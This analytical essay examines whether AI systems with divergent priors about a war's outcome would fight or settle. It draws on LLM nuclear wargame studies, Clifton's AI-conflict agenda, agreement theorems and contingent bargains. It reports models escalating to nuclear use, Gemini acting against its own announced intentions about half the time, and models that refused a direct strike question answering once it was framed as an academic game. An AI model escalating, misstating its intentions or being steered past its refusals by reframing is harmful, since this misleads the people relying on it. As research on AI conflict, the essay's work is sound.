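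Models that have few wars to learn from may still agree, because they may rely on the same books about war and so share the assumptions of the people who wrote them. The evidence suggests that leading models will often give similar forecasts where there are many outcomes to learn from. It is much less informative about their forecasts of who would win a war, and the conflict study shows that two models can have very different default answers about a poorly covered country.

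### Simulated crises between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) also set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in invented wars between two nuclear-armed states, with each model playing a state's leader. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale hidden from the models, with the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000.

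| Model | Average error in predicting the opponent | How far the opponent's action exceeded the prediction, on average | Predictions within 50 points | Predictions at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate aggression, and Gemini tended to overestimate it. These are errors about what an opponent will do, like Russia's mistake about Japan's intentions in 1904, rather than about who would win.

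The table cannot show that the models had different priors. To compare priors, a researcher needs forecasts of the same event based on the same information, but these models were predicting different opponents. Gemini was the hardest to predict, since its actions matched its announcements only half the time. Claude and GPT-5.2 faced it more often than Gemini faced itself. The game was also designed to give players private information. In 86 per cent of the games, the program at some point replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

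The games do show that behaviour depends strongly on the situation. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. In a contest over resources, whoever held more territory at the deadline took everything. Because the players could not divide the prize, they had a reason to fight even if they agreed about the odds. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

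The games between copies of the same model are the most relevant to divergent priors. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and one had won by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Copies have identical weights, so a difference in training cannot explain why the two Claudes fought. They played different roles with different military strengths, and one game per model is very little evidence. But the Claude game shows that a fight between AI players need not come from different priors.

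League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, doubt that such games reveal fixed dispositions. They ran a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, and let the AI players set their own aims and describe their own moves. The players avoided war, and avoided it again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives may matter more than the models. They contrast this with the view of Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training text that is "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies". League and Dawson acknowledge that they ran each version only a few times, too few to tell which explanation is right.

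Small changes in presentation also affect how models respond. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game where only one side has nuclear weapons. Several, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine made a choice when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Such a refusal comes from a model's tuning and doesn't show who the model expects to win.

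Even a consistent difference in behaviour has more than one explanation. A player may escalate because it expects the other side to back down, or because it cares less about the damage if the other side does not. Researchers often cannot tell which explanation is right from the choices alone. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulated crisis over Greenland with eight models in six roles, considers the second explanation by estimating how much weight each model puts on different goals. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, adds that when a language model also decides what happens in a game, it shapes both what the players attempt and what counts as the result. He would use open-ended wargames only to look for failures in AI systems that might influence decisions, not to guide planning or crisis response.

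To test priors better, a researcher could leave out the fighting and give two models the same file on a possible war between A and B. Each model would estimate A's chance of winning, first as a neutral analyst, then as an adviser to A, and then as an adviser to B. A gap between the neutral estimates would come from how the models were built and trained. A gap that appeared only when they took sides would resemble the self-serving bias of the students who read the accident file as plaintiffs or defendants, and even two copies of the same model could show it. If a model adds 0.15 to the chances of whichever side it advises, and both governments use it, their estimates of their own chances will add up to 1.3, even though the model's neutral forecast is the same for both.

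## Would AI systems that disagree fight or settle?

Suppose two governments run this test and find a real difference between their AI systems. A's system gives a neutral estimate of 0.8 for A's chance of winning, while B's system gives 0.7 for B's chance. Each government believes its own system. As before, the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 20, so A would demand at least 60 and B at least 50. No fixed division can satisfy both, because their demands add up to 110. They could still avoid war by removing the disagreement, or by finding a settlement that doesn't require them to agree on the odds. AI systems that made such decisions themselves would have the same options.

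### What researchers have said about priors

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* is a research agenda by Jesse Clifton on how to prevent conflict between very powerful AI systems, drawing on fields including game theory and international relations. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020), Clifton argues that unless developers coordinate, their AI agents will not share priors about each other's private information, or even know each other's priors. He thinks many priors may be reasonable, especially for an agent whose beliefs are "some complicated property of a neural network".

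Clifton's example is extortion. One agent, the Threatener, demands payment from another, the Target, and may or may not have committed itself to carrying out its threat. Suppose the Target would lose 20 by paying and 100 if the threat were carried out. The Target will pay only if it thinks the chance that the Threatener is committed is above 0.2. If the Threatener believes the Target puts this chance at 0.5, it will commit itself and expect to be paid. But if the Target actually puts the chance at 0.1, it will refuse, and the Threatener will carry out the threat, leaving both worse off. Clifton shows that this cannot happen if the two agents use the same prior, because the Threatener could then predict the refusal.

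However, the Threatener goes wrong because it doesn't know the Target's estimate. If it had known that the Target's estimate was 0.1, it would have made no threat, no matter how much its own estimate differed. Only the Target knows its own estimate, so this is a case of private information. A reader commenting on *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* similarly objects that the problem is part of the larger one of not knowing everything about the other player. A and B, by contrast, know each other's estimates and still have no fixed division to agree on.

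Clifton proposes that developers agree in advance on how their agents will arrive at a common prior in dangerous encounters. The agents could use a formula that measures how well each possible probability fits the data both have seen, and adopt the best fit. They could not simply average their reported estimates, because the Target would gain by understating its own. The formula would work best with plenty of data. With an untested weapon there would be little, and the choice of formula would largely determine the answer, so developers would have to choose it before they knew which side it would favour. In *Collaborative game specification*, Clifton (2021) adds that agents may also fail to reach a bargain if they model their situation differently.

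A later list of the causes of conflict does not include different priors. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) is a series that considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human or greater abilities. In one part, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton gives three main reasons why rational agents might end up with an outcome worse for all of them than some alternative. Two are Fearon's private information and inability to commit. The third is failure to coordinate, for example when agents have bound themselves to incompatible demands. Clifton believes the full list is complete, apart from a few implausible cases.

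The war between A and B is hard to place on this list. If A wins, it ends up with 80 and B with −20, and both would have preferred a peaceful division of 90 and 10. The war was therefore costly by Clifton's definition, but neither side hid anything, and no fixed division would have satisfied both before the war. Clifton could reply that A and B should have agreed on terms that depended on some later event, and must have failed to because they couldn't commit to those terms. Whether that reply works depends on which events they could have tied the terms to.

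*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) surveys what could go wrong when advanced AI systems interact. Its case studies are sorted under ten headings, including conflict, information asymmetries, and commitment and trust, but none is for differences in priors. The survey describes Clifton's agenda as closely related work that focuses more on research directions than on explaining the risks.

### Could they talk themselves into agreement?

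The two systems could start by exchanging estimates. If they shared a prior, Aumann's theorem implies that they would end up agreeing, and Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, shows that they would not need to talk for long. Let ε be the gap between their estimates that they are willing to tolerate, and δ the chance that they are still further apart than that when they stop. The number of messages they need is then at most of the order of

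**1 / (δε²)**

If both numbers are 0.1, this comes to about 1,000 messages, no matter how much the two systems know. The bound stays the same even if each message is only two bits long.

The limit exists because two people with a common prior can't keep surprising each other. When their estimates differ by more than ε, hearing the other's estimate reduces the listener's expected squared error by roughly ε². As long as the chance of such a gap is at least δ, each message reduces the expected squared error by about δε² on average. That error starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below zero, so this can continue for at most about 1/(δε²) messages.

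Such agents would respond to each other's estimates far more strongly than people do. In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 per cent, and Alice tells him she puts it at 90. Bob might move to 85 or to 95, depending on what else he knows, but Alice should expect him to move to 90 on average.

Aaronson's result persuaded him that honest, rational people don't disagree because reaching agreement would take too long, so he returned to the question of where different priors come from. Like Hanson, he asks how anyone can favour a prior that they might have received by accident. Neural networks can get different priors this way. Suppose A's and B's systems have the same design and training text, and differ only in their random starting weights. Chance could have given each government the other's system, so neither has any reason to prefer its own forecast.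 If they average the two forecasts of A's chance of winning, 0.8 and 0.3, they get 0.55 and can easily settle. But if the developers chose different designs or training text, each government can claim that its own developer chose better.

Aaronson's bound requires a common prior, so it doesn't cover that case. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior with a requirement on each party's track record. In its example, a doctor and an AI model discuss a new patient every day, taking turns to state the probability of an outcome, and later learn whether it occurred. Each party's predictions must be right on average over the days when it made the same prediction in reply to the same prediction from the other. If the doctor says 0.3 and the model replies 0.8 on 100 days, the outcome must occur on 80 of them.

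Two parties that meet this condition cannot keep disagreeing. Suppose that on those 100 days, and no others, the model opened with 0.8, the doctor answered 0.3 and the model repeated 0.8. The doctor meets the condition only if the outcome occurs on 30 of those days, and the model only if it occurs on 80, so they cannot both meet it. Collina and colleagues prove that after enough days, the two come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. Their final predictions are also more accurate than either party's first predictions. Developers can convert any existing model into one that approximately meets the condition, whoever it is talking to.

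Rival governments could build up such a record by having their systems forecast elections, harvests and border incidents. But the theorem allows the two systems to disagree on some days, and the day of the crisis could be one of them. A government could also report its system's estimates honestly for years and lie when war was at stake. Collina and colleagues have a faster version in which the two parties exchange only recommended actions, but both must make their recommendations for the same person's benefit, which rivals would not do.

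Exchanging recommendations can also be a poor way to find the best action. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) finds that the exchange can take arbitrarily many bits even in a problem that needs little communication. The value of what the parties agree on falls exponentially as the problem needs more communication.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) assumes neither a common prior nor a track record. It considers people and AI systems that want to agree about a set of tasks. For two agents and one task, its bound on the number of messages is on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible states of the world. If a state consists of 40 yes-or-no facts, D is about a trillion. Limits on computing power and noise in the messages make agreement much slower still.

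In Nayebi's method, the agents first exchange messages that let them rule out possibilities. Once they have ruled out enough, some single prior could account for all their beliefs. The method finds that prior and has every agent use it from then on. Nayebi argues that the agents will rule out enough because, as long as they disagree, some message will eventually surprise one of them and so rule something out.

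This argument fails for the two staffs that watched the gun trial together, because neither learns anything from the other's announcement. The method can make progress only while the agents have private information to reveal. Even if it found a common prior, a rival government would have no obvious reason to adopt it, whereas an AI assistant could be designed to do so.

### Could data show that one system is wrong?

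If talk does not help, the governments could test their systems. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows that when two models differ substantially on many cases, the difference itself shows where to look for an error.

Suppose both systems forecast whether fighting followed each of 1,000 past crises. They differ widely on 200 of these, for which A's system gives an average chance of 0.7 and B's gives 0.4. The governments check the record and find that fighting followed in 90 of the 200, or 45 per cent, so A's system was 0.25 too high on average. A can subtract 0.25 from the system's forecasts for that group, which reduces its average squared error over all 1,000 crises by 0.0125. The governments then look for another group on which the systems differ, and repeat. Because average squared error must lie between 0 and 1, each system can go through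 at most 80 corrections of this size. The governments stop when the two systems agree on nearly every case.

This method suits AI systems much better than generals, because it involves collecting as many as a thousand forecasts and then correcting some of the forecaster's beliefs directly, for example by subtracting 0.25, which nobody can do with a general. The method can also help when simple models have picked out different factors, because the corrected model can be more complicated than either original. Roth and colleagues attribute lasting disagreement between equally accurate models to restrictions that developers placed on the models' form.

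The method guarantees agreement rather than truth, but the two governments need only agreement to settle. Their main difficulty is that the guarantee covers almost all cases, but not necessarily the one they care about. Roth and colleagues imagine a person called Kasey, who is among the 1 per cent of people on whom two models still disagree after the corrections. They suggest that a panel of experts could study such people individually, or that Kasey could be given the benefit of the doubt, since there are few people like him. A dispute between two governments on the verge of war may also be one of the exceptions, and they can't both be given the benefit of the doubt. Experts may also disagree about the dispute, as Kirshner says they routinely do.

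The guarantee also assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the old ones. The two systems could agree about all 1,000 past crises and still give 0.8 and 0.7 for a war with a weapon that none of those crises involved.

### Betting instead of fighting

Two sides that can't remove their disagreement may still be able to use it. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties, such as nations, that have different beliefs and jointly own a machine that acts for both. He asks which policies for the machine are efficient, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. He proves that an efficient machine must always choose the action that maximises

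**w1 × P1(o) × E1[U1] + w2 × P2(o) × E2[U2]**

Here w1 and w2 are the starting weights on the two parties' interests. E1[U1] is party 1's expected payoff under its own beliefs, and P1(o) is the probability that party 1 assigned in advance to the machine's observations so far. The terms for party 2 are defined the same way, using party 2's beliefs. Over time, the machine therefore gives more weight to the interests of whichever party better predicted its observations.

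Critch gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose robot is about to divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 27. The second policy is a bet, and both prefer it because they disagree. Critch shows that no machine that gives fixed weights to their interests could do as well for both.

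A contingent agreement is a settlement whose terms depend on an event that both sides can later observe. War also works like a bet, because it gives the prize to whoever turns out to be stronger, but it destroys 40. A and B would both gain by making the same bet without fighting, but nobody can observe who would have won a war that never happened, so they have to bet on something else.

### A trial in place of a war

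Suppose A and B agree to test A's new gun. If it passes, A gets 75 and B gets 25. If it fails, the shares are reversed. Each side thinks it is as likely to win the trial as it is to win a war, and A puts its chance at 0.8 while B puts its own at 0.7. A then expects 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 25 = 65 from the trial, and B expects 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 25 = 60. Both would rather hold the trial than fight.

| How they settle the dispute | What A expects | What B expects | Total |
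|---|---|---|---|
| War | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Trial, with 75 for the winner and 25 for the loser | 65 | 60 | 125 |
| Trial for the whole prize | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Coin toss for the whole prize | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The coin toss fails because the two sides agree on its odds. Any lottery with agreed odds gives them expectations that add up to 100, and together they need at least 110 to give up a war. Clifton mentions a lottery as a way to settle disputes that involve private information. One side discloses its strength, and the two then draw lots, with that side's odds set to its chance of winning a war. This works if disclosure leads both sides to agree on that chance. A and B need a lottery that depends on an event whose odds they disagree about.

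They must also disagree about the trial in the right direction. With shares of 75 and 25, A will accept the trial only if it thinks its chance of winning is at least 0.7, and B only if it thinks its own chance is at least 0.5. If A thinks its gun is good but that a trial would reveal this no better than a coin toss, it expects 50 from the trial and prefers war. Bargaining then fails because there is no observable event on which both sides would bet. This failure involves neither private information nor a lack of commitment, and it has no obvious place on Clifton's list.

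The trial does not have to be informative about the war for A and B to sign. They could bet on a football match if they disagreed about it strongly enough. What they learn from the trial becomes important once one of them has lost.

### Would they keep to the result?

Suppose both sides agree that A is certain to win a war if the gun works and certain to lose if it doesn't. A therefore puts the probability that the gun works at 0.8, and B puts it at 0.3. They also agree that the trial is right nine times out of ten. The table shows what each side expects from war once the result is known.

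| Result of the trial | A's estimate of its own chance | War value to A | B's estimate of its own chance | War value to B | Shares for A that satisfy both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun passes | 0.97 | 77 | 0.21 | 1 | 77 to 99 |
| Gun fails | 0.31 | 11 | 0.95 | 75 | 11 to 24 |

The winner has an incentive to break the agreement. If the gun passes, A expects 77 from war but gets only 75 from the agreement. B has a similar but smaller incentive if the gun fails. The loser has no reason to break the agreement, since 25 is more than it now expects from war. Giving the winner 80 and the loser 20 would solve this problem, because each side would then prefer its share to war whatever the result. Before the trial, A would expect about 64 from these terms and B about 60, so both would still sign.

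This agreement would need no outside enforcement, because both sides accept the trial as evidence. They could even hold the trial first and bargain afterwards. But if the gun passed, they would have to argue over the wide range between 77 and 99, and A might demand too much.

If they had bet on a football match, the loser would have learned nothing about the war. A would receive 20 while still expecting 60 from fighting, so it would have reason to fight. The same would happen if B thought that success in trials had nothing to do with success in battle. In both cases, a promise neither side could break would prevent the war, so these are commitment problems, and Clifton's imagined reply is correct about them.

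Even a trial that both sides accept may not secure a lasting peace if the prize adds to the winner's power. A side that wins most of the disputed land may become strong enough to take the rest. A comment on the version of the research agenda that the Effective Altruism Foundation published notes that a state whose power is growing may be unable to commit to a settlement, even when both sides know everything and can divide the prize. B might then prefer to fight before the trial rather than risk being too weak to fight afterwards.

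AI systems might be better than governments at making binding promises. Clifton suggests that two of them could jointly build a successor designed to act according to their treaty. But he warns that early systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can build such successors, and that a greater ability to commit could also make threats more common. Such commitments might even prevent a trial. If A's system had already bound itself never to accept less than 60, and B's never to accept less than 50, neither could agree to terms that might leave it with 20. Clifton suggests making such commitments conditional, so that the two sides move on to another procedure if their demands conflict. That procedure could be a trial.

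### Can a side gain by pretending to be confident?

Suppose again that each side thinks it is as likely to win the trial as a war. A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 but tells B that its system's estimate is 0.95. A side with that estimate would expect 75 from war and only 72.5 from a trial that gives the winner 75 and the loser 25, so A appears to have good reason to refuse such a trial. A demands 80 if it wins and 30 if it loses. B would then expect 55, still more than the 50 it expects from war, so it may give in. If it does, the lie raises A's expected payoff from 65 to 70.

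If B exaggerates as well, they may reject every trial that would have suited them both. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems that his theorem leaves open, along with what each party could get by refusing to cooperate. His theorem assumes that each party knows what the other believes. Two governments can share every fact about the war and still not meet this assumption, because only each government knows how confident it actually is. A war caused by feigned priors is therefore a war over private information, even though the priors do differ.

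The terms of the trial can remove part of the temptation to bluff. In a trial for the whole prize, a side with a chance p of winning expects 100p, whereas war would give it 100p − 20. The trial is better by 20 whatever p is, so neither side has to state its estimate, and A gains nothing by claiming 0.95. A could still lie about something else, such as how little it minds the costs of war. But the loser of such a trial gets nothing. In the earlier example, A still expects 11 from war after its gun fails, so it would fight unless something bound it to the result. Giving the loser a share of the prize makes defeat easier to accept but does less to discourage bluffing.

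AI systems might also be able to prove what they believe. A could let B question its system directly, whereas no government could safely let a rival question its generals. B would have to make sure that A actually relied on this system and had not tuned it to sound confident. Inspection could also expose military secrets. Clifton suggests that AI systems could avoid this by making copies of themselves that inspect one another and report back only what the bargain requires. He acknowledges that it may be hard for complex systems to verify that the other side has disclosed everything relevant.

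### Could they fight the war in a simulation?

A simulated war would cost almost nothing, and the two sides could run it as often as they liked. But if they run it too often, they lose the disagreement that makes betting on it attractive. Suppose they have run the simulation 1,000 times and A has won 550 of them, so both now give A a 0.55 chance of winning the next run. If the winner of that run gets 75 and the loser gets 25, A expects 52.5 and B expects 47.5. Both would rather fight a real war, unless the simulation has also changed their minds about who would win one.

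They could instead agree, before either has seen the program work, to let a single run decide. Each side would then have a reason to obtain a copy and test it in secret. If A was eager to sign, B would have to wonder whether A already knew the result, just as Alice had to wonder why Bob was willing to play dice. They might solve this private-information problem by having a third party keep the program and run it once, after both had signed.

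Agreeing on the simulation's rules is harder, because the two sides may disagree about exactly what the rules must specify, such as how much a better gun helps against entrenched infantry. A would expect a simulation built on B's assumptions to favour B, and would refuse to be bound by it. However, a simulation could help two sides that accept the same rules but cannot work out what follows from them, like two chess players who disagree about a position. The results could bring their estimates together, and then a fixed division would satisfy both without a bet.

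A limited real contest avoids the argument over rules, because nobody has to program the outcome. A and B could each send a small force to fight for a single hill, with the winner getting 75 and the loser 25. If each thinks its odds in this battle are the same as in the whole war, A will agree if the battle costs it at most 5, and B will agree if it costs B at most 10. The battle would therefore have to be very small, and the loser could plausibly argue that it doesn't show who would win a war.
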